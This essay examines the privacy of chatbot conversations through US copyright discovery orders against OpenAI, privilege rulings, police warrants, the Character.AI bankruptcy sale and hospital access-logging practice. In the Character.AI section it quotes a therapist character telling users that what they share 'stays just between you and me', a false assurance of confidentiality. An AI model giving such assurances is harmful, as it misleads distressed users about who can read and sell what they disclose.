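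OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered free and paid personal accounts, but not Enterprise or Edu accounts, or businesses whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing anything. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

In June, the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in force. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Many more users presumably delete chats because the subject is illness, money or religion, and OpenAI had to keep those chats too.

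The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI returned to its usual deletion schedule but kept some of its data from April to September 2025 because the Times still wanted it. OpenAI said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It gave no end date for the rest, so an American's deleted chat from that summer may still exist.

OpenAI's deletion promise had always made an exception for legal duties, so OpenAI did not break its word, but users still lost the deletion they had counted on. In a motion for sanctions filed in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers suing OpenAI, allege that it went on deleting logs after the order, and that more than a million chats chosen as evidence disappeared before it handed the evidence over. If this is true, some users got the deletion they were promised only because OpenAI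 disobeyed a court. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were objecting to routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). No ruling on the motion has been reported.

### From 20 million chats to 108 million

Preserved chats stay with the provider until a court orders it to hand them over. The publishers wanted a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI then objected to handing over all 20 million and proposed to search them itself, giving the publishers only the chats that might contain text from the Times, along with general data on how people used ChatGPT.

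This would have kept most strangers' conversations out of the case, but Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over all 20 million and refused to reconsider in December. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026), she reasoned that even chats without the publishers' text could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. By that reasoning, a conversation about prayer, like almost any other chat, could be relevant as an example of what else people do with ChatGPT.

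In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI told users that the Times's outside lawyers and technical consultants would be able to read chats it had drawn at random from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI promised to remove identifying details first but did not offer users a way to withdraw their chats.

Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Wang had relied on three safeguards: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting by court order how the lawyers could use the material. Stein also found the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phone calls the government had wiretapped, because the users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI.

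OpenAI first handed over the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions. Wang put this at over a thousand per conversation and called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version in January. Readers can still infer a great deal about a user after names are removed, and a court that needs readable text will not let a company remove much more.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, bringing the total to 108 million. The additional logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The two sides were to discuss privacy protections in a confidential settlement conference (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026),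 in which the people who wrote the chats had no part.

The publishers say 78 million of these chats were in a collection that OpenAI had assembled and de-identified by June 2023 for its own tests. In May 2026 OpenAI told them that the collection had been available for inspection since April 2025 on a computer set up for their lawyers. If so, the lawyers could have read 78 million chats seven months before OpenAI told users it was fighting to protect 20 million. The publishers say they had not known the collection was on that computer. A retention rule would also have to cover internal research copies like these.

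In early November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### Heppner, Warner and a litigant's own chats

In smaller cases, the other side usually gets a conversation from the person who wrote it. A Washington Post review, summarised in TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The real number is probably higher, because much evidence never becomes public. In one case, a teenager, R.K.C., sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a chat in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about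 a million-dollar settlement. His lawyer says the messages did not affect the outcome.

American civil courts let each side demand material that is relevant and proportionate to the dispute. In a custody case, a spouse's lawyer could ask for the Sunday school teacher's chats about losing faith, and a judge would have to decide whether the chats had any bearing on the children.

Two rulings in February 2026 dealt with people who had used a chatbot to prepare for a legal case. In *United States v. Heppner*, New York prosecutors charged the financier Bradley Heppner with fraud. After learning of the investigation, Heppner had used Claude to write reports on possible defences, which he later gave to his lawyers. FBI agents found the reports when they searched his home, and Judge Jed Rakoff allowed the prosecutors to read them. He held that attorney-client privilege did not apply, because Claude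 is not a lawyer and because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose data to the authorities. He also held that the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation, did not protect the reports, because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Sohyon Warner sued her former employer in Michigan without a lawyer, and the company demanded records of her use of AI tools. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand, treating the records as work product. He reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, so typing into it does not reveal anything to an opponent.

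The two rulings conflict only in part. People normally lose attorney-client privilege by sharing a communication with any outsider, but they lose work-product protection only by sharing the material with an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will get it. Warner was also acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers who had not directed his preparation. The judges still seem to disagree about whether a person's own preparation deserves protection when no lawyer directed it. Neither ruling binds other courts, and Christakis calls the question unsettled in a June 2026 sequel to his comparison of chatbots.

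Under Rakoff's reasoning, if a chatbot company's privacy policy reserves the right to disclose conversations, a court may treat that as proof that the user could not expect confidentiality, even if the company has never disclosed anything. The exception then weakens the user's legal protection against everyone else.

### Whether courts should recognise an AI privilege

Sam Altman responded to the preservation order by calling for an "AI privilege", which no court has recognised. He argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

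Federal judges can create new privileges, as the Supreme Court did for therapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond*. But the Court relied partly on the fact that all 50 states already protected conversations with therapists in some form, and there is no such consensus about chatbots. Existing privileges also rest on the listener's professional or religious duties, which a chatbot does not have.

The best argument for a privilege is that it would encourage candour, as it was in *Jaffee*. A privilege would also reduce an inequality by giving people who describe their despair to a free app some of the legal protection that people who can afford a therapist already have. In the Times case, it would have given the millions of users who were not parties a stronger objection than that the court should give their privacy some weight.

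Critics can object that a privilege hides evidence of harm, but the strength of that objection depends on who holds the privilege. A patient can waive the therapist's privilege, so if users held the AI privilege, Michael Lines could still use his log against OpenAI. The victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting would be worse off, because they need the attacker's chats and whoever represents her estate might refuse to waive it. A privilege held by the provider would be much harder to defend. OpenAI is the defendant in many of these cases, which is a reason to examine Altman's proposal carefully but not to assume he is wrong.

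Deciding which conversations the privilege covers would also be difficult. Protecting every request for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula would go far beyond the reasons for the therapist's privilege. Limiting the privilege to health, legal or spiritual advice would mean sorting chats by subject, and sorting 20 million of them would itself be a large intrusion. A privilege held by users, with exceptions for serious danger and crime, seems reasonable for individual disputes, but it would do little to limit bulk demands unless the court presumed that all the chats were private. It also would not prevent the provider from keeping, selling or losing the chats.

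### What police can demand from a provider

The main American law on police access to stored messages is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with email and remote storage in mind. It requires police to meet a higher legal standard to obtain more revealing information.

| What the police want | What they normally need |
|---|---|
| A user's name, payment details and login times | A subpoena, which usually requires no judge |
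| Other account records | A court order based on specific facts that show their relevance |
| The text of conversations | A warrant from a judge who finds probable cause to expect evidence of a crime |

The Act still lets the government obtain some stored messages with a legal demand weaker than a warrant. A federal appeals court rejected this for email in 2010, and large providers now generally insist on a warrant for message content. Courts have not fully settled how the Act applies to chatbots, where the company's own software is the other party to the conversation.

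Without a judge's approval, police can also ask a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and can renew the request for another 90 days. Christakis notes that such requests quietly override both user deletion and temporary chats. Because they cover only existing records, a provider that deletes chats sooner has less text to preserve.

OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025. That number is still small, but TechSpot reports that it is over four times as many as a year earlier. Police often find the conversations on a suspect's phone and never contact the company. Sometimes the company contacts the police first, as OpenAI did about a Florida man who had described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend.

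A provider that complies with a targeted warrant breaks no written promise, because providers tell users that they comply with valid legal demands. A judge has also checked the reasons for the warrant. But a court can forbid the provider from telling the user, who then cannot object before the police read the conversations.

### Demands for everyone who typed a phrase

Police use a reverse warrant to find out which of a company's users match a piece of information. After an arson attack on a house in Denver killed five people in 2020, police asked Google who had searched for the address in the days before the attack. The results led them to three teenagers. Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence in 2023 because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not declare such warrants valid in general.

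Christakis calls the chatbot version a "reverse-prompt warrant". In 2025 Forbes reported on a similar early request, in which federal investigators asked OpenAI to identify the person who had entered particular prompts. A suspect had already shown those prompts to an undercover agent, so the request concerned one person. A broader warrant could affect many innocent people. If somebody set fire to a church, police might ask the provider to identify every user who had written angrily about it. The provider would have to search everybody's conversations to compile the list, which could include the Sunday school teacher.

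The Supreme Court considered a similar method in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Google's location data led them to Okello Chatrie. He had turned on Google's location history, so the government could argue that he had voluntarily given Google the information.

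The justices rejected that argument by six votes to three. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy. In 2018 the court had required a warrant for days or months of location data from phone companies. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) points out that Chatrie's case concerned only two hours of data.

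A person's conversation about God or suicide is more revealing than two hours of their movements, so the ruling strengthens the case that police need a warrant for chats. It does not settle whether a reverse-prompt warrant, which seeks everyone who typed a phrase, would be valid. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority left lower courts to decide whether the geofence warrant met the standards of probable cause (a good reason to search) and particularity (a precise description of what to search for). A reverse-prompt warrant would be most vulnerable on those two points.

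Kagan's reasoning is also in tension with Judge Stein's view, six months earlier, that ChatGPT users have a weaker privacy interest because they disclosed their chats voluntarily. Both rulings can stand, because *Chatrie* limits government searches and Stein was ruling on evidence in a private lawsuit. A newspaper's lawyers could therefore obtain millions of chats without showing that any user had done wrong, while the police would need probable cause.

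Google had meanwhile begun storing location histories on users' own phones, so it can no longer answer most geofence warrants.

### How Character.AI's chats came up for sale

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, some of which present themselves as therapists. When two consumer groups ran tests, one of these therapist characters told the user, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes this from a court filing by the attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C.

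Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. The company planned to sell all or most of its assets. It had faced lawsuits from families who blamed its chatbots for harming their children, and had settled one over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III.

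Section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code restricts when a company in this position may sell its customers' personal information. The restriction applies if the company told customers that it would not transfer the information to outsiders and that policy was still in force when it filed for bankruptcy. The company may then sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it after a hearing and advice from a consumer privacy ombudsman. Before approving a sale, the judge must consider the circumstances and find that nobody has shown it would break another law.

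Under Section 332, the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, appoints an independent ombudsman to advise the judge. The ombudsman can examine the privacy policy, what customers would gain or lose from the sale, and ways to reduce any harm, but cannot veto the sale.

Congress added these rules in 2005, after the bankrupt online shop Toysmart tried to sell a customer list it had promised never to share. Toysmart's majority owner, a Disney subsidiary, eventually paid to have the list destroyed. But a company that reserves the right to transfer data in a bankruptcy has made no promise for section 363(b)(1) to enforce. Character Technologies argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). A judge probably wouldn't treat a fictional therapist's assurance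 as company policy, although a user in distress is more likely to have read the assurance than the policy.

### Objections, an ombudsman and an unknown bidder

On 27 October the US Trustee objected to the company's plans and asked for an ombudsman to advise on which data it could sell and on what terms. The attorneys general wanted one too. On 30 October Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. Rijo reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) that the company's draft sale contract, filed in early November, omitted all nine conditions the states had set for user data.

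The court later ordered the appointment, and on 18 November the US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson. On 14 November, Character Technologies had named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before, as the opening bidder for the app and its users' data, at $10 million. According to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Character Technologies tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. Shannon insisted on disclosure, and the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

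The contract that the two companies signed on 16 November gave users little protection. It required a court order allowing chats and account data to be transferred without anyone's further consent, and a court finding that the buyer was not liable for anything that had happened between users and chatbots before the sale. Character Technologies made promises about privacy and age checks, but Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) notes that these would expire when the sale closed. The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for after that.

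Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that forty-two attorneys general objected. They counted more than 21 million American accounts with chat histories and said that 2.1 million of them belonged to minors. In their filing of 20 November, they asked Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on them. Character Technologies acknowledges that it trains models on users' interactions. Jones argues that deleting a child's chats would therefore not remove what the company had built from them, and cites two cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models along with the data.

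### The winning bid

The auction took place on 1 December. The next day the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney separately won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. If the states' figures are right, Smirks and Pangs is paying less than $2 for each adult American account, and that price includes the app, brand and models.

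The company says it will not transfer under-18 users' accounts or data. This is a substantial concession, but it protects only the children the company has identified as children. A 15-year-old who gave a false birth date and passed any later checks would count as an adult. The exclusion covers accounts and their data, so it does not clearly answer the states' objection about models already trained on children's chats.

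The announcement also denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer". The company says Smirks and Pangs will run the app and needs the chat histories so that people can keep using their accounts. This argument has some merit. Many users would be upset to lose years of conversations, and a business that depends on those users has more reason to treat them well than a data broker does. Still, the conversations are passing to a new owner for money, and that owner could later write a different privacy policy unless the final terms are stricter than the November contract.

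It would be fairer for the company to ask each user's permission before transferring their chats, and to delete the chats of anyone who doesn't agree. Many people would ignore the request, so the company would have less to sell and its creditors would receive less. A less costly option is to warn everyone and give them time to delete their chats before the sale. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, about 1.9 million of its roughly 15 million customers asked it to delete their data before the sale. Neil Richards, the law professor who developed the idea of intellectual privacy, was the ombudsman in that case.

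As of 5 December 2026, Shannon had not yet approved the sale. He had scheduled the hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the transfer around the end of the month. He could still attach conditions, such as requiring the buyer to follow the existing privacy policy, but the November contract let Smirks and Pangs refuse obligations it had not accepted. If that deal failed, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, would have the right to buy the app and its adult users' chats.

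## What health care learned from logging who opens a record

Some of a provider's own staff can read conversations without any court order or sale. Hospitals have long had the same problem, because a curious colleague or an angry former spouse who works there may be tempted to open a patient's file. They deal with it partly by logging who opens each record, and these logs work much better when somebody checks them promptly than when they go unread.

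### Records of staff and records of users

An access log records the staff's actions and not the user's words, so a provider can keep it much longer than the conversation. Suppose a safety reviewer opens the Sunday school teacher's chat. The log entry might give the time, the reviewer's staff number, the conversation number and the reason, "safety alert". The company could delete the chat after 30 days and keep the entry for six years.

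This separation can hide misuse. A reviewer who wanted to read a neighbour's chat could enter "safety alert" as the reason, and once the chat and its safety label are gone, an auditor can no longer tell whether there was an alert. Someone therefore has to compare the entries with the alerts while both still exist.

### What HIPAA requires

HIPAA's Security Rule requires organisations that hold electronic health records to have ways to "record and examine activity" in their systems (45 CFR 164.312(b)). The current text, in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, also requires a unique name or number for each user. Without one, a log might show only that somebody at the reception desk had opened a file.

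TRICARE's *Audit Controls* (2003), a guide from the US military's health programme, explains that a different section, 164.308, requires organisations to review what these systems record. HIPAA does not say how often they must do this, and Schellman, a compliance assessment firm, points out that it does not specify what to log either. A small clinic can therefore choose a simpler system than a large hospital, but a careless organisation can also do very little until something goes wrong.

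How long hospitals must keep the logs is disputed. Section 164.316(b) requires documents to be kept for six years from the date they were created or last in effect, whichever is later, according to FindLaw's *Policies and procedures and documentation requirements*. This applies to written security policies and to records of any "action, activity, or assessment" that the rule requires an organisation to document. LDM Law (2023) notes that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, has not said whether the details in an access log count as such records.

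The rule can be read broadly, so that opening a file counts as an activity and the hospital must keep every log entry for six years. A narrower reading covers only the hospital's own compliance work, such as a note that the privacy officer checked the logs in March and found two problems. The narrow reading fits the wording slightly better, because 164.312(b) requires hospitals to record activity but does not mention documenting it. The broad reading is safer, because HHS can seek penalties for up to six years after a violation and a hospital without logs would struggle to defend itself. Schellman recommends keeping relevant logs for at least six years if the organisation can afford it.

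HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025. Among other changes, organisations would have to audit their compliance every year. The duty to keep access logs would move to another paragraph, because 164.312(b) would become the encryption standard. Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, report that the government now classes the proposal as a "long-term action". The previous target for final action was May 2026. In November 2026 the EHR Association, the trade group for makers of medical-record software, was still asking HHS which technical standards it meant (*HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"*, 2026).

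Alder (2026) reports in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* that HHS did issue a final HIPAA rule that month, but that it amends the Privacy Rule, which covers the use of health information and patients' rights to it. The 2003 wording on audit controls still applies.

### Why therapists keep some notes apart

HIPAA gives psychotherapy notes more protection than other health records. A mental health professional's notes on what was said in a counselling session qualify only if the professional keeps them separate from the rest of the patient's record. Session times, medication, test results and summaries of the diagnosis, symptoms or progress do not qualify.

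A clinic can generally use the ordinary record for treatment and billing without asking the patient, but it needs the patient's written authorisation for most uses of psychotherapy notes. The exceptions include treatment by the therapist who wrote the notes, training, defence against a lawsuit by the patient, and prevention of a serious and imminent threat.

A chatbot provider could copy HIPAA's division by storing the text of conversations apart from account details and safety labels, and letting far fewer people open the text. The division suits simple scores better than OpenAI's safety summaries. A summary that wrongly describes someone as suicidal could do more harm than the conversation itself, yet HIPAA's approach would put the summary in the less protected record.

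Two other features of the rule fit chatbots poorly. HIPAA gives patients no right to see psychotherapy notes, partly because they contain the therapist's private thinking, but a chatbot user wrote half of the conversation. The extra protection also depends on a therapist choosing what to put in the separate notes. If a chatbot provider picked out confessional chats in the same way, it would create another religion box, so it would do better to store the text of every chat separately.

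### The nurse who could not prove who had read her file

In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights dealt with a Finnish public hospital that could not determine who had opened a patient's record. The patient, whom the court called I, worked as a nurse in its eye clinic and was treated for HIV at the same hospital. Early in 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her diagnosis.

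At the time, staff throughout the hospital could open the patient register. After she told her doctor of her suspicions, the hospital restricted her record to the clinic treating her and registered her under a false name. In 1996 she asked the county authorities to find out who had read her file. The hospital's system showed only the five most recent times her file had been opened, and it listed the unit but not the person. It erased that information once the file went back to the archives.

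She sued the health authority that ran the hospital and lost. The Finnish Court of Appeal believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks but found no firm evidence that anyone had read the file unlawfully. It also ordered her to pay the other side's legal costs.

The judges in Strasbourg ruled unanimously that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life. They considered it unfair to require proof that she could not provide because the hospital had kept such poor records. A full access log, or a rule restricting the file to the people treating her, would have put her in a better position. The court awarded her €8,000 for distress and €25,771.80 for legal costs.

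The court also held that the chance to claim compensation afterwards was not enough. The hospital had to provide "practical and effective protection" against unauthorised access from the start, so even a perfect log might fall short if everyone could open the register. The Finnish state was directly responsible because the hospital was public. A private chatbot company is in a different position, but the judges' point about proof still applies, because a user who suspects an employee of reading their chats depends on records that only the company can keep.

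### What people may learn from an access log

In *Pankki S* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in the EU have a right to know when and why staff opened their data, but normally not who opened it. J.M. worked at a Finnish bank, where colleagues looked at his customer data several times in November and December 2013. The bank later dismissed him. In May 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply, he asked for the colleagues' names and the dates and reasons they had looked at his data.

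The bank explained that someone with J.M.'s surname owed money to a customer he advised. Its internal auditors had checked whether J.M. was the debtor, which could have meant a conflict of interest, and found no conflict. The bank refused to name the employees.

The court reasoned that dates help a person check whether the company had a lawful reason at the time. The number of consultations also helps them judge whether the stated purpose is true. For instance, checking a surname might take a few consultations but is unlikely to take forty.

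Employees' names are harder to obtain because they are also the employees' personal data. J.M. doubted the bank's explanation but did not claim that his colleagues had acted without instructions. The court pointed out that he could complain to the data protection authority, which can demand the information it needs from the bank. An employee who reads a customer's file out of curiosity is not following instructions, so the customer would have a better argument for learning the name. But if the employee enters a plausible reason for opening the file, the customer may never discover that the employee was acting out of curiosity.

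The court found that the bank's line of business did not affect the right of access. In the United States, HHS proposed in 2011 to give patients a report of everyone who had opened their electronic records. After objections to the burden, it later said it would withdraw the proposal.

Both Finnish cases support keeping access logs for years, because a log kept for only one year would not have helped either person. The applicant known as I complained more than four years after she first became suspicious, and J.M. asked for details more than four years after his colleagues had looked at his data.

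### Snooping at three American hospital systems

Between 2005 and 2008, staff at UCLA's hospitals repeatedly looked at patients' records without permission, according to HHS's *UCLA Health System Settle Potential Violations*. After two celebrities complained, UCLA agreed to pay $865,500 and accept an independent monitor for three years. The Los Angeles Times's *UCLA hospitals to pay $865,500 for breaches of celebrities' privacy* (2011) reports that the hospitals had repeatedly caught and fired employees for looking at the records of dozens of celebrities, including Britney Spears.

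Detection and dismissal did not stop everyone at UCLA from snooping. But a film star's file is more tempting than most, and nobody can count the employees who wanted to look but decided against it.

Nobody regularly checked the access logs at Memorial Healthcare System in Florida. Someone used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open patient information every day from April 2011 to April 2012, affecting 80,000 people. Memorial had identified the lack of regular checks as a danger in its own risk analyses from 2007 onwards. It paid $5.5 million in 2017, according to HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017). An access log can identify the account that opened a file, but not the person using it. Closing the former employee's account would have prevented access by that route.

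In the third case, 23 security guards in the emergency department of Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State used their own logins to look at the records of 419 patients, including some treatment notes, without a work-related reason. The hospital reported the breach, and HHS began investigating in May 2018. The hospital agreed to pay $240,000 and accept two years of monitoring, according to HHS's *Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington settles breach that affected 419 people* (2023). Logs could help trace the guards, but blocking their access to treatment notes would have been simpler.

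These settlements cannot show how well access logs usually deter staff, because HHS investigates failures, and hospitals that prevent snooping do not appear in its announcements.

### A trial of warning emails

Better evidence on deterrence comes from a trial run at a large American teaching hospital from January to July 2018. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 medical staff whom a monitoring system had detected opening the records of patients they were not treating.

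That night, 219 of them received an email saying that the hospital had identified the access and knew of no work-related reason for it, and that unauthorised access violated patients' privacy. The other 225 received no email. The hospital postponed all disciplinary action until the trial ended so that punishment would not affect the results.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
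| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |
| Average violations per person, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

The warning was associated with a 95% lower rate of repeat offending. The monitoring system logged both groups in the same way, so logging alone cannot explain the difference. Four in ten of the people who received no warning offended again, and more than a quarter of their repeat violations came within ten days. A quarterly check would have come too late to prevent those.

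In the unwarned group, 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient as before. This suggests that most of these employees were interested in a particular person. An employee of a chatbot company might similarly look up an ex-partner or a member of their own congregation.

The study is described as nonrandomised in its title, but according to the text, the hospital chose the warned employees at random. The description of the statistics also mentions hospitals' Medicaid costs, which have nothing to do with this trial. Still, the reported counts match the averages, and small differences between the groups could hardly explain a gap between 2% and 40%. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records and so had an interest in a good result.

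The trial cannot show whether access logs prevent a first offence, because everyone in it had already opened a record without permission. Some of the warned employees may also have looked at records in ways the system did not detect, such as by asking a colleague.

### Emergency access

A strict access rule can endanger a patient. If someone arrives unconscious, a doctor who has never treated them may need their record at once. HIPAA requires a procedure for obtaining records in an emergency but leaves its design to the organisation.

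Many hospitals use a method called "break the glass", named after fire alarms behind a glass panel. When a doctor tries to open a record they do not normally have access to, the computer warns them and asks for a reason, and sometimes their password again. The file then opens immediately, and the system marks the entry so that someone can check it later. Finland's government defended a similar approach in *I v. Finland*, arguing that a hospital could not verify every request in advance because staff often needed records urgently.

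The method works only if staff use it rarely. In 2006 Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg published a study of access logs from a Norwegian hospital records system that relied heavily on such exceptions. They found that staff used them too often for them to count as exceptions. Checking the log for misuse was not feasible because it was so large and so many of the reasons staff gave were standard phrases or uninformative.

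Staff can overuse emergency access without meaning harm. Patients move between wards and colleagues cover for one another, so rules based on a fixed list of patients soon stop matching the work. Staff then learn to click through the warning. Røstad and Edsberg suggested using the log to find out which ordinary tasks forced staff to use emergency access, so that the hospital could change the normal rules and have fewer entries to check.

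### How a chatbot company differs from a clinic

A chatbot can answer a user without anyone at the company reading the chat. The company can lock every conversation by default and treat each human reading as an exception, as Anthropic already does for some business customers. Locking records this way would be impractical on a busy ward, where staff need to read patients' records to treat them.

Snooping is also harder to recognise at a chatbot company. The hospital's software could compare each reader with the list of people treating the patient, but a chatbot company has no such list. It can instead require a safety alert, support request or legal demand for each reading, and use software to check that one exists. If reviewers opened 100,000 flagged chats, the software could match most of them to a genuine alert, and a person would need to investigate only the rest.

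When employees read conversations to improve a model, their access can't be checked against an alert, because the company may just want a sample of ordinary conversations. The company could choose the sample at random and prevent reviewers from searching for a name or picking a chat. That would make it hard for an employee to use the task to find an ex-partner, though they might still recognise someone by chance.

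Doctors and nurses also have professional duties and can lose their licences for snooping. A contractor who reads chats for a technology company may lose only that job, so the company has more reason to limit what the contractor can open. Chatbot companies also face weaker outside supervision. HHS can investigate a hospital's access logs, but not those of most consumer chatbots. In the EU, a data protection authority could demand a chatbot company's logs, but only after someone complained or the authority opened an investigation itself.

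Hospitals keep patient records partly because the next doctor may need them and partly because the law often requires it. A chatbot company has no general duty to keep conversations, so it can log who opens them, as hospitals do with patient records, without storing the conversations long term.

Some staff may still be able to avoid the log. An engineer who copies a database directly might leave no entry in the program that reviewers use, so the company also has to record direct access. It should prevent the people it monitors from editing the entries. If its logs had gaps like those in Vastaamo's, the company could not tell users whether anyone had read their chats.

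### When a program does the reading

Software does most of the reading at a chatbot company. HIPAA already treats programs as possible readers, since section 164.312 limits access to "persons or software programs" with access rights. HHS (2017) explained in a newsletter on audit controls that audit trails cover the activity of application processes as well as users.

Applying this literally to a chatbot would create a new privacy problem. Several programs may process each message, and logging each program's access would show exactly when the person used the chatbot. If the company kept those entries for six years, it would still have this timeline, including any late-night use, long after deleting the messages.

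A check that runs on every message reveals nothing about a particular user, so the company could record it once, with its purpose, version and dates of use. But a program that searches for one user, looks for a phrase in everyone's chats or writes a note about someone's mental health could affect an individual, who may want to know about it later. If police demanded a list of everyone who had written angrily about a church, for example, the company should log the search even if no employee opened a chat.

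Programs also increasingly decide which records people read. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health*, describe a model that analyses therapy sessions and ranks them by urgency for a supervisor. Their design logs every access. In a test on 22 sessions, the model identified risk correctly in only 63.6%. If a supervisor opens a session because of its ranking, a log entry that names only the supervisor omits the main reason for the access. The entry should also identify the program and its version, so that an auditor can check whether the program repeatedly sends harmless conversations to human readers.

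### What an entry can reveal about the user

A log entry that gives a user's name and the reason "suicide risk" exposes that user even if the entry leaves out the conversation. A stolen list of the accounts that the crisis team had opened would resemble Vastaamo's list of patients, and it could include people whom a program had flagged by mistake.

A broader reason, such as "safety review", reveals less because it could also refer to fraud or a threat against someone else. But it gives an auditor less to check, and standard phrases were part of the problem in Norway. It might also tell a European user too little about the purpose of the access to satisfy *Pankki S*. The company could keep a broad reason in the long-term log and the details in a separate file that it deletes sooner. It could also replace the account name with a code and store the key elsewhere, so that a thief would need both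 the log and the key to identify the account.

Telling users that someone has opened their conversation carries risks. An email saying "our safety team reviewed your conversation" could reach a spouse who shares the account, or frighten a person with scrupulosity who already believes their thoughts are dangerous. Showing the log entry only after the user logs in and asks for it would reduce that risk, but people who don't know the log exists would never ask.

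## Retention and access rules that follow

The sorting problem is that a chatbot company would have to search everyone's conversations for signs of belief before it could give talk of belief special protection, and that search itself uses special category data.

According to a paper on chatbot laws summarised by PYMNTS, a business news site, companies often have to process sensitive inferences about users' health to detect mental health risks. This may conflict with privacy laws on consent and data minimisation. The paper recommends safe harbours, which protect companies from liability if they follow set rules.

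A provider could sort conversations automatically, offer a private mode that users choose, or protect every conversation equally. Equal protection is best for conversations about belief, although it has drawbacks.

### Automatic sorting

By default, Claude does not save topics such as health, religious beliefs or politics to its memory, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can turn this filter off. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of sensitive information a user may want Claude to remember. The filter affects only memory, so the chat itself stays in the user's history.

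In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 American adults about things they had told a chatbot and later wanted it to forget. They recruited only people who had had this experience, so the survey cannot show how common it is. They sorted the 179 incidents into 15 categories. These include health, family, ideological beliefs (religion, politics and morals) and emotionally vulnerable disclosure (guilt, shame and despair). The Sunday school teacher's message about losing faith would fit at least two of them. Some participants had revealed more than they intended because they were distressed, short of sleep or drunk.

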